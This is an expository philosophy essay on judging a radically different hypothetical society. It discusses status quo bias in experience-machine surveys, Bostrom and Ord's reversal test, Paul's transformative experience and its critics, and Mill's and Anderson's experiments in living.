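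Someone might decline the offer out of attachment to her present life, even if she did not care about reality, because accepting means giving up her marriage, her street and her work for a life she knows little about. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) count a preference for the status quo as bias only when it is inappropriate. One of their examples is a study of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

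Some of this may be sensible, since a family used to power cuts may already own a generator. Bostrom and Ord accept that individual studies have other explanations, and rely on the research as a whole. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the classic scenarios with more than 600 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in choices about budgets, investments and college jobs, but not in a choice of car colour.

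### Turning the offer round

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking readers to imagine that they are already in Nozick's experience machine. If they would refuse to connect because they value reality, they should now want to leave. de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried this scenario on students. In the vignette, part of which appears in the student essay *a response to experience machine* (2022), the reader is told that she was connected by mistake, in place of someone else. She can return to her real life, or stay and have the conversation erased from her memory.

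Groups of 24 students read different accounts of the life outside. The table combines results from The Chronicle of Higher Education with one cited in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013).

| What students learned about their real life | Share who stayed in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 59% |
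| They are prisoners in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concludes that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether it is virtual or real. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025), lists risk aversion as a further influence. The Monaco result is the most striking, because half the students passed up a life that was both real and luxurious. But that group had only 24 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent. De Brigard also never asked these students Nozick's original question. When Weijers asked it of 79 others, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality.

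A rough calculation shows how much attachment to the present might explain. Suppose that some people choose reality however the question is put, some always choose the machine, and the rest keep whatever they have. Under Nozick's offer only the machine-lovers plug in, so they make up 16 per cent. In the reversed case with no details, the machine-lovers and the keepers both stay:

16% + keepers = 46%, so keepers = 30% and reality-lovers = 54%

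The figures come from different samples and different vignettes, so the result could be quite wrong. It suggests an interpretation between Nozick's and De Brigard's, in which a large minority would keep whatever life they had, and about half would choose reality whether their current life was real or simulated.

### What people would be leaving

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's groups were too small and that De Brigard reported too little about how he ran the experiment. Smith also thought the reversed cases differ from Nozick's in how they treat relationships. A person who leaves the machine loses everyone she has known, but Nozick doesn't make clear whether a person who enters it can keep experiencing her friends and family. Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries. In a version that emphasised having to start life anew in reality, 71 per cent chose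 to stay in the machine. Weijers concedes that the difference Smith identified may make status quo bias appear considerably stronger, though he thinks some bias would remain after correcting for it.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, later tested the effect of relationships in a study of Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Of 140 people offered a machine of their own, 42 per cent thought they should accept. Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted machines and were permanently out of reach. In this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept. Apparently, many people who rejected the first offer wanted to stay in reality for the sake of the people in it, which is not obviously a bias but is also not devotion to reality as such.

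The same motive can distort how someone judges W in advance. A reader who imagines emigrating alone to the example society may refuse because she would leave her sister behind, but under most proposals for a new society her sister would live there too.

Smith's most general objection is that someone filling in a survey can't adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since people who don't face the choice are calmer and may reason better. That reply is fair if the survey is meant to reveal what is valuable, but weaker if an advocate wants to predict what people would choose when they really faced the choice.

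### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers agrees with De Brigard about the bias, but points out that in the reversed cases it favours the machine, which is now the status quo, and so gives people an irrelevant reason to choose it. He therefore wrote a series of vignettes that remove the distorting factors one at a time, and gave each first-year student one of them. Removing irrelevant details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points over Nozick's version. Asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the student raised it by another 12. In the last version, Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so he has no single status quo, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. This added 12 more points, and about 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine for him.

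Of the students who refused Nozick's offer, 34 per cent gave reasons that Weijers classed as resisting the thought experiment's assumptions, for example that the machine might malfunction. He attributed another 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination, including those of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this second classification unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. It also reports a study by Guido Löhr (2018), who found imaginative failures of this sort in 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's.

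When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill removes the tank and the electrodes, which may have put people off, but it also changes only how they feel, so they still see their real surroundings and talk to their real friends. Accepting the pill and refusing the machine may therefore be consistent. It is hard to make an unfamiliar option seem familiar without also changing what people give up by choosing it.

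### What the refusals still support

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think that contact with reality is good for a person but that pleasure counts for more, so that a very enjoyable life in the machine is better than a much duller real one. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since far more students stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the vignette so that Boris would be equally happy and live equally long whichever life he chose. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

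The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated the complaint, read the written explanations, and found that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) makes a more damaging criticism, which is that people give up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that reality has no value of its own should therefore choose it, in case she is wrong.

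Together, the surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. They don't support Nozick's assumption that nearly everyone would refuse. An advocate of W could ask someone who dislikes it similar pairs of questions. If that person still prefers paid work when the two societies are equally happy, she probably values something about it. How much happiness she would give up to keep it is a separate question.

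K. Inglis (2021) asked about a whole world instead of one person's choice. In a survey at a Chinese university, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had people imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that produces constant pure pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent called this a good future that we should want to achieve. People may have found it boring or disgusting because the machine doesn't supply even simulated friends or novels. Inglis also didn't reverse the question to check for status quo bias.

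### The Reversal Test

The reversed machine cases change which option is the status quo. EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this from Bostrom and Ord's test, which keeps the same status quo and asks about a change in the opposite direction. Their test suits the example society's 200-year lives because lifespan is a single quantity that can go up or down.

1. Pick a quantity that the proposal would change. Here, healthy lives would lengthen from 80 years to 200.
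2. Ask the critic whether this would make things worse overall. Suppose she says yes.
3. Ask whether a change the other way, to 40 years, would make things better.
4. If she says yes, her view is consistent, and the test gives no reason to suspect bias.
5. If she says no, ask why 80 should be the best value.
6. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Step 5 is based on an argument about local optima, which are values where a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if its present value were one.

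Because 40 and 200 are so far apart, the critic can say that 80 is better than either without claiming that 80 is best. She may think the best length is 110. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a local optimum. An advocate should therefore try smaller steps. Someone who would hate to die at 75 will find it hard to explain why 85 would be worse than 80, and the advocate can then ask about 90 and 95. If the critic stops him at 110, she has accepted lives 30 years longer than ours and can still reject W.

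The US President's Council on Bioethics nearly applied the test to itself. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it asked whether, if very long lives lose some of their worth, people had already extended life too far. It then said it would not favour shorter lives, though it didn't consider the present lifespan ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it didn't pursue the question further. American life expectancy had risen by 30 years over the previous century, so a critic who opposed any change in 1900 would have been defending a much lower life expectancy. If critics in every period favour the lifespan they have, bias is a likely explanation.

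Some opponents of change pass the test. Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

### The Double Reversal Test

A critic may answer step 5 by saying that 80 isn't ideal but that changing it would be costly or dangerous. Bostrom and Ord designed a longer test to deal with this. Their main example is a poison that lowers intelligence, but they also sketch a version for lifespan:

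1. Imagine a pollutant that would shorten healthy lives from 80 years to 70.
2. Ask whether people should take a permanent treatment that slows ageing just enough to keep them at 80. Most critics would say yes.
3. Years later the pollutant starts to disappear. If nobody intervenes, lives will lengthen to 90.
4. Ask whether people should do something to stay at 80, such as taking up heavy smoking.
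5. If not, there is a strong initial case for using the treatment today, when there is no pollutant.

Bostrom and Ord argue that the answer at step 4 already accounts for costs and risks, because people who let their lives lengthen to 90 would have to bear them. An advocate would have to repeat the test twelve times to reach 200 in steps of ten years, and the critic could change her answer in any round.

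The example of smoking makes step 4 too easy, since smoking does harm besides shortening life. A painless pill that only shortened life would be a fairer comparison. Even then, a critic may refuse the pill because she thinks it wrong to shorten lives deliberately, an objection outside the scope of the tests, which Bostrom and Ord say cover only consequences. Letting lives lengthen is also the default at step 4, so a reluctance to interfere could influence her answer. The test may then reveal a conflict between two kinds of attachment to the present, one to a familiar lifespan and the other to letting things take their course, without showing which she should give up.

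### Reasons to keep what exists

Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord fail to recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. Bostrom and Ord accept that it can be reasonable to keep an imperfect arrangement. They say that few people doubt the metric system is superior, but that it is unclear whether the United States should adopt it, because the costs of switching may exceed the benefits. They add that such costs occur only once, while the benefits last. But a 55-year-old carpenter whose trade disappears may suffer the loss without living to see much of the benefit.

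Risk can also justify refusing a world that is probably better. Suppose W has a 60 per cent chance of being 10 units better than A and a 40 per cent chance of being 20 units worse:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

A critic who accepts these figures should decline W, even though she thinks it will probably be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, since unexpected gains are possible too. But the critic is relying on the size of the possible loss, and her case is stronger if nobody could undo the change.

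In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to preserve particular valuable things, and not only to increase the total amount of value, even if replacing those things would involve no burden or risk. Replacing a good painting with a slightly better one would increase the total, but the original would be lost. Cohen thinks this loss gives us a reason to refuse, though a large enough gain can outweigh it. He doesn't extend this protection to injustice, which has no value to preserve. Jacob Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), uses a similar idea to argue that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational.

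This kind of conservatism fits some features of A better than others. Existing families, languages and crafts are valuable things that people could lose. But it is hard to see what valuable thing anyone would preserve by keeping lifespans at 80 years. So a conservative has a stronger case against group child-rearing than against longer lives.

Her reason for keeping A is also not a criticism of W, since people in W would have the same kind of reason to keep what is valuable there. The advocate can separate the two objections by asking her to imagine volunteers setting up W on an uninhabited island while A carries on unchanged. If she doesn't object, she was mainly trying to protect A. If she still thinks W would be a bad place to live, she dislikes something about it, and the advocate needs to find out what.

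### When many things change at once

Bostrom and Ord offer their test for changes to a continuous quantity, such as working hours. An advocate of the 20-hour week can ask a critic whether 60 hours would be better. The opposite of abolishing wages is less clear. The number of adults raising a child can go down as well as up, but a critic of eight-parent groups has an obvious reason for preferring two parents to one or eight. One parent is easily exhausted, and eight may each leave the work to the others. Giving this reason meets the test's challenge, even if the critic turns out to be wrong.

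The value of one feature of a society can also depend on the others. A life of 200 years might be delightful, but dreary if 150 of them were spent in paid work. A critic can reasonably say that 80 years is about right given the careers, marriages and pensions built around it. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar answer about height, since clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present size. But this is no objection to W if the careers and pensions would change as well.

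An advocate could reverse the whole package and ask about a world with 40-year lives, longer working hours and one adult per child. Nearly everyone would reject it. If W were only a small step from A, that rejection would be evidence for W, because when a small change makes things worse, the opposite change usually makes them better. The inference fails when W is far from A. Ten features that can each rise, fall or stay the same allow 59,048 combinations of changes (3 to the tenth power, minus 1). Some of them would very probably improve A, but that is no reason to think W is one of them.

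Swapping the status quo, as De Brigard did, works better for judging a whole world. The critic imagines that she has always lived in the example society, and that someone proposes to introduce wages, shorten lives to 80 and assign each child to two adults. If she would also vote against these changes, her original refusal probably came partly from attachment to whatever she has. But she has to imagine a lifetime in that society from a description, and she may get that wrong too.

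## Experiences that cannot be judged beforehand

A reader who overestimates how bored she would be in W can correct herself once she learns how common that mistake is. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person can't know what some experiences are like until she has had them, however careful and well informed she is, and that they may change what she cares about. Paul calls these transformative experiences. If moving to W would be one, the reader can't decide whether to go by picturing her life there, because no description would let her picture it correctly.

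### The vampire's offer

Paul's main example, in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), is the reader's one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, but permanent. Modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so she wouldn't have to kill people. All her friends have already become vampires. They tell her that they would never go back and that their lives have a new sense of purpose, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul says the reader can't compare her life with a vampire's, since she knows only one of them. Relying solely on her friends would also be unwise, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

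Real choices can have the same structure. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, lists going to college, having a child, joining the military and emigrating. Such experiences can be epistemically transformative, which means they teach a person what something is like when she couldn't have learned it any other way. They can also be personally transformative, which means they change her core preferences or her idea of who she is. A transformative experience in the strict sense does both. Tasting durian fruit for the first time teaches her something new but doesn't otherwise change her life. Paul's model for this kind of learning is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has grown up in a black-and-white room and read all the science of colour. When she first sees a red fire engine, she learns what red looks like.

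Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, reconstruct the argument premise by premise. With the change in values added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a transformative experience, a person can't know what it will be like for her.
2. The experience may change what she values, in ways she can't predict.
3. What it will be like is central to her choice.
4. If she doesn't know something central to her choice, she can't rank the options.
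5. A choice can be rational only if she can rank the options.
6. So she can't make this choice rationally.

Reuter and Messerli take the conclusion to be that the choice to accept the bite falls outside the scope of rationality, not that it is irrational. Paul also aims the argument at people who choose in the ordinary way, by imagining each future and picking the one they prefer.

### The missing number

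Decision theorists usually say that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

She lists the outcomes an option could lead to, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Paul's difficulty is with U, the value of an outcome. Part of that value comes from what it is like to live the outcome, which Paul calls its subjective value. Let S stand for this part and N for the rest, such as fairness or the effects on other people. If the two parts simply add up, the value of W is:

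U(W) = S(W) + N(W)

A reader may be able to estimate N(W) from a description. But if she can't estimate S(W), she can't calculate U(W) or compare it with the value of staying in A. Villiger (2024), in the review article *Transformative Experience*, explains that on Paul's view the unknown part could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the person knows. The reader also doesn't know what she will value once she gets to W, which is the second premise, so she would have to decide whether to judge by those values or by her present ones.

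Paul's examples are mostly single events. A woman who has her first child usually keeps her language, friends and profession, so she can predict much of her life as a mother. Someone who moves to the example society loses several of these at once. She may have been out of work before, but among people who had jobs. She may have helped raise a niece, but not with seven other adults, and not expecting to do it again at 140. The reader in Paul's story can at least ask her vampire friends what their lives are like, but if nobody has built W yet, nobody can say what it is like to live there.

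Much of life in W would still be familiar, such as eating breakfast or arguing with family. Paul's argument applies only to new kinds of experience.

### How complete is the ignorance?

Many philosophers reject the first premise for the cases Paul cares about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that new parents are typically short of sleep and money, and many childless people know what that is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can start from an evening's babysitting and gradually build up to imagining life as a parent. Nomy Arpaly says the trouble is often that a detail hasn't occurred to us. For example, few people have considered that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached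 the stomach, though anyone could have worked it out. An advocate of W can help with this kind of ignorance by pointing out the details.

Paul replies that if Harman already knew enough about what parenthood is like, then becoming a parent wasn't transformative for her. This makes the first premise true by definition, so the dispute becomes how many experiences are transformative. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a critic tells Paul that her argument is less universal once she sets aside everyone who has spent time with younger siblings or nieces. Paul agrees that second and third children are less clear cases and says she focuses on the first. By the same reasoning, the example society might be transformative for a childless banker and much less so for a retired nurse who grew up in a commune.

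Zimmerman and Ullman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, modelled how people use what they know to judge something new. In their model, people sort experiences into a taxonomy and estimate the value of a new one from those most similar to it. Someone who comes across a yellow grape for the first time can predict its taste from red and green ones, and someone who has never eaten a grape can use other fruit. This may explain why some features of W are harder to judge than others. Life without wages is similar to familiar experiences such as retirement, but hardly any experience is similar to having a memory that stretches back 150 years, and none would be similar to having a new sense.

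Ismael (2019) argues in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* that the case of Mary, who has never seen red, is the wrong model for most big decisions. Seeing red is a simple sensation that a person either has had or hasn't. What it is like to be married, or to live in New York instead of Tucson, depends on emotions and habits that build up over years, and people can understand it to different degrees. Ismael thinks they can also train themselves to imagine it better. Novels let them follow another person's life from the inside. Someone who stays close to a friend with cancer lives through the illness partly from the friend's perspective. Travel and making new types of friends also help.

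Ismael says our assumptions about other people's inner lives are often very wrong. She compares a day taken out of a life to a note taken out of a melody. A reader could therefore picture a resident's day correctly, hour by hour, and still miss what it is like for someone with that resident's past. A forty-year-old who is thinking of moving to W has a slightly easier task, because she needs to imagine W as a newcomer with her own history would find it, not as a native does.

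Ismael offers no evidence that people with trained imaginations make better forecasts. Villiger does report a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This is evidence against the idea that novelty makes feelings especially hard to predict. Paul could answer that a woman may correctly predict that motherhood will make her happy and still not know what it is like. But that gap in her knowledge matters less if she mainly wants to know whether she would be happy.

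### Treating future values as uncertain

Richard Pettigrew proposes to handle one's future values like any other unknown quantity. A person who doesn't know how much she would value life in W can still assign probabilities to the possible answers, using evidence about people who have made similar changes. Suppose a society like W already exists abroad, and a woman rates her present life at 50 out of 100. Of the people who have emigrated there, 60 per cent now rate their lives at 80 and 40 per cent at 20. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, the expected value of emigrating is:

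0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56

Since 56 is more than 50, she should go, even though she has no idea what life there is like.

The result depends on whether the emigrants resemble her. Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Even if half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, perhaps only one in ten of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have one can't assume that the figure of one half applies to her. Similarly, if only 40 per cent of the carpenters who emigrated came to love the new society, the expected value of emigrating for a carpenter would be 44, and she should stay at home. When a change affects most of a person's life, it is hard to tell beforehand which of her traits will matter. The calculation also assumes that ratings from people with different values fit on one scale, and Pettigrew's full theory requires weighing the values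 of a person's past, present and future selves against each other.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa defend a simpler use of testimony. They imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, so people can apparently learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like. Rachel McKinnon's example is gender transition. Someone may not know what life after transition will be like, but if her present life is bad enough, she can still have good reason to transition. A reader in A who expects to die young of an untreated disease might reasonably take the same attitude to W.

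Testimony about the box is easier to trust than testimony about vampires, because looking into the box doesn't alter the witnesses. Paul suggests that Dracula's kiss may twist the desires of his converts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether a transformation can make people lose their knowledge of what experiences were like for them before. If it can, a vampire who says her new life is better may no longer know what she is comparing it with. A sceptical reader could ask for plainer facts, such as how often vampires fall ill and how many deliberately walk into the sun.

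A person's past experiences are another source of evidence. Villiger, in *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023), accepts that the unknown value of an experience can outweigh the known values, but argues that someone who wants the experience can learn from how earlier transformative experiences turned out when she had wanted those too. This could help a reader who is enthusiastic about W, but it is less useful to one who doesn't want to go.

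Paul advises people to consult friends and scientists before they decide, but says their testimony is of limited help. She objects that these proposals replace the original question. A woman who emigrates because a calculation came to 56 isn't choosing based on what her life would be like. She is also treating her future self as another person whose satisfaction she has to estimate. Paul thinks a choice this personal should be authentic, which requires the woman to assign the values herself by imagining the outcomes.

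People do care about deciding in this way, but a choice made in another way can still be rational. Patients agree to operations because of recovery rates, and few of us would call them irrational. Yoaav Isaacs argues, in Villiger's summary, that standard decision theory never required people to consult their own utilities to form preferences. On his view, a transformative choice is just a very uncertain choice. Ismael thinks Paul's idea of authenticity is mistaken. Most of what changes people is accidental, such as a book they pick up while waiting for someone or a conversation in a taxi, and she thinks living authentically means staying open to such changes. Paul's demand has even less force when someone is judging a whole society. A voter who supports W because of the emigrants' ratings is deciding mostly for other people, so what W would be like for her is a small part of what she has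 to consider.

The calculation also has a weakness when W is very different from A. Steele and Stefánsson treat transformative choice as a case of what decision theorists call awareness growth, the discovery of possibilities a person hadn't thought of. Nobody today can list everything that might go wrong between friends who have known each other for 170 years. A reader can set aside some probability for outcomes she hasn't thought of, but she has little basis for deciding how good or bad they would be.

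### How much the experience counts

Reuter and Messerli accept the first premise and attack the third. They imagine a woman who is deciding whether to have a child. Her partner's wishes count for 40 per cent of her decision, money for 35 per cent, and what motherhood will be like for 25 per cent. Her partner is strongly in favour, and money favours neither side. Without the experience, the scores are:

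Child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

No child: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

If the experience counted entirely against having a child, the second score would rise by 0.25 to 0.425, still lower than the first. The woman can therefore rank her options without knowing what motherhood is like. Reuter and Messerli calculate that Paul's argument is certain to succeed only if the experience makes up at least half of the decision.

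In an online survey, people imagined considering parenthood and rated six criteria from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important). Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) repeated the survey in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*. All the participants counted in the table were childless.

| Criterion | First survey (53 people) | Repeat (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
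| Costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli gave two other groups stranger choices. Among 39 people who considered the vampire's offer, the experience came second (6.79), behind being happy to change as a person (7.18). Another 41 imagined that aliens had taken over the Earth and that they could either live under unknown alien rule or start a new life on an unknown planet. They rated the experience highest, at 7.15, though not significantly above the other criteria. The experience ranked higher in the cases that most resemble moving to a new world, although its rating was highest for parenthood.

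Reuter and Messerli converted the ratings for parenthood into shares of the decision, and the experience received 17 per cent on average. They also went through every combination of the other five criteria favouring or opposing having a child. In about 65 per cent of these combinations, the experience couldn't have changed the result.

The 17 per cent is less informative than it looks. Anyone who rated all six criteria equally would give the experience one sixth of the total, or 16.7 per cent. To give it half, they would have to rate it as highly as the other five combined, so those five ratings could total no more than 10 points, the maximum for a single criterion. Few people would answer like that, even if they cared about the experience more than anything else. Besides, people may talk to a partner and read about babies partly to learn what parenthood is like.

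Chituc and colleagues offer another explanation, the evaluability bias, which is the tendency to give little weight to things that are hard to evaluate, even when they matter to us. A man who knows nothing about diamonds may choose one by size because he can't judge its clarity, though he would care about clarity if someone taught him to see it. People who know that they can't tell what parenthood is like may leave it out of their decision for the same reason. To test this, the researchers offered participants an imaginary trip to spend 24 hours in their own future as a parent and return with perfect memories of it. Of the 100 participants, 76 said they would go, and 91 per cent of those would pay. The median offer was $150, but a few very large ones raised the mean to $137,450. Among people who wanted children but weren't certain, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those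 certain they didn't want any.

Many people evidently want to know what parenthood is like, especially if they haven't decided whether to have children, but this may not be their main consideration. A payment of $150 is small for help with a decision that lasts for decades, although nobody was spending real money. Some participants may have just liked the idea of time travel. Chituc and colleagues think this unlikely, since it wouldn't explain why uncertain people were keener, but they propose to check by asking parents who are considering a second child. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (Zoh, Paul and Crockett, 2024), a later paper, makes the same case. Averages can't settle the third premise for an individual. If a woman cares above all about what W would be like to live in, it doesn't help her that most people care more about money.

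All these participants made imaginary choices. Researchers can rarely produce a transformative experience on demand, though the Open Encyclopedia mentions laboratory studies of psychedelic drugs as an exception. Other researchers have begun to collect people's own accounts of experiences that changed them. It is still unclear how sudden or gradual such changes are, and one of the main alternatives to Paul's view depends on their being gradual.

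### Choosing to find out, and learning to care

Paul's own solution is for a person to ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, rather than which life would be better. This discovery has value for her even if the experience is bad.

Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted the proposal. If an unknown experience can outweigh everything else a person knows about her options, critics ask why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. Satisfying one's curiosity is not worth forty years of suffering. The value of discovery also can't settle a choice between two transformative options, and a choice between worlds may well be of that kind. A thirty-year-old who stays in A will probably face old age and bereavement, and would discover a new self there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that having a child to find out what it is like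 shows no concern for the child, though Paul could answer that ordinary self-interest has the same fault. A parliament that adopted W out of curiosity would show just as little concern for its citizens.

Agnes Callard thinks that people often acquire new values gradually, through a process she calls aspiration. A beginner who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. But she has some idea that there is something worth appreciating, which gives her a provisional reason to keep trying. Callard calls this a proleptic reason. She sees parenthood similarly. Many people think and learn about it for a long time before they decide to have a child, so the decision falls in the middle of a longer change.

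A lawyer who suspects that her job takes up too much of her life could approach a world without wages gradually, by cutting her week to four days, taking up the cello, and spending time with retired people who seem to live well. She couldn't yet say whether she would endorse W, but she would have a reason for the next step and would know more after taking it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly advises making big decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

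Aspiration helps only people who already see something in the value they are trying to acquire. A carpenter who is proud of earning his living may see no value in a life without wages, and then he has no proleptic reason to begin. Some features of W also can't be approached in steps, since no adult can gradually come to have had eight parents. Small steps can also lead somewhere bad. A boy who joins a gang may slowly learn to appreciate what its members admire, but his appreciation doesn't prove that it was worth learning.

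### What a reader can judge from outside

Paul's argument is about S(W), the value of what it is like to live in W. A reader can often estimate much of N(W) without having lived there, though a change in her values might alter some of N(W) too.

| Feature of the example society | What a reader can judge from A | What she may have to live there to know |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lives of 200 years | Who gets the treatment, and how many people die young | What it is like to look back on 150 years of adult life |
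| No paid work | Whether everyone has food and medical care, and who cleans the sewers | Whether anything replaces the pride of earning a living |
| Group child-rearing | Rates of injury and neglect, and whether parents may refuse | What it is like to love a child as one of eight parents |

Sometimes the facts in the middle column are enough. If the society took infants from unwilling parents by force, a reader could reject it without knowing what belonging to a child-rearing group is like. The known facts can also favour W so strongly that the experience couldn't reverse the result. On the simple formula above, W is better than A whenever:

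N(W) − N(A) > S(A) − S(W)

Suppose a reader scores W 30 points higher than A for health, safety and freedom, and is confident that life in A is at most 20 points better to experience. She can prefer W without picturing life there, because she only needs a limit on how much worse it could be to experience.

Paul would say that nobody can set such a limit for a wholly new kind of experience, and she may be right about vampires. But the people of the example society would still have human minds, so readers can learn something about how bad their lives might be from people who have retired early, lived in communes or reached a hundred. Readers can learn much less about the lives of Bostrom's posthumans, because nobody has had their capacities.

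## What a period of living in the new world adds

A couple who return from two years in a pilot town know things they could not have learned from reading the proposal. They have had months of free mornings and have argued with six other adults about bedtimes. Their judgment should therefore be better informed than one made in advance. But the two years may also have changed what they care about, or simply got them used to the place, and they may not be able to tell which.

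### Mill's own experiment

Mill, in *On Liberty*, argues that people should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk, so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He treats customs as only presumptive evidence of what experience has taught other people, because their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misinterpreted it, or its lessons may not suit someone with an unusual character. The same cautions apply to a trial. The couple may have stayed too briefly or misunderstood what they saw, and a town that suited them may not suit the carpenter.

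The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that experiments in living can test a theory of what is good. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) explains that her main example is John Stuart Mill's own life. Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasures differ in amount but not in quality. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself at twenty whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't be, and fell into a depression for which Bentham's theory offered no remedy. The literary scholar George Landow notes that the poetry of Wordsworth and Coleridge was crucial to his recovery.

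For Anderson, the crucial test of a conception of the good is whether it gives a person a self-understanding that she finds compelling and that can explain and resolve her crisis. Bentham's conception failed this test when Mill tried to live by it. This is a stricter test than a high satisfaction score. Interviewers could ask the couple whether the pilot town's ideals helped them make sense of what went wrong there as well as what went well.

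John Stuart Mill's breakdown is limited evidence, since it is a single case and might show only that his father, James Mill, was a harsh teacher. The test can also give the wrong answer. A new member of a cult may find that its doctrine seems to explain her earlier misery and relieves it, even though the doctrine is false.

### Experiments by whole societies

Anderson's approach draws heavily on the American philosopher John Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought people should test value judgements by acting on them, then seeing whether they can accept the consequences and whether living by a different judgement works better. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, uses this idea to distinguish moral progress from mere change. Assuming that the new norms are better would beg the question, so she looks at how the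 change came about. If people changed their norms through learning, for example from experiments in living, there is reason to believe that the change was progress.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, concludes that experiments correct moral bias more reliably when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. The paper examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after abolishing slavery. Freed people contested the terms of their work, and the systems that emerged gave them more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have. A planter might have judged the same experiments by how much sugar they produced. In a pilot of the example society, the people affected would include the children.

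Rydenfelt's *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics* discusses the objection that the consequences of a policy don't determine which ethical perspective we should judge them from. Suppose the pilot town gives people more time with their friends but leaves many of them feeling useless. Two observers can agree on both findings and still disagree about whether the pilot succeeded. More results will help them agree only if they share some standards, or if one of them learns something that gives her a reason to change hers.

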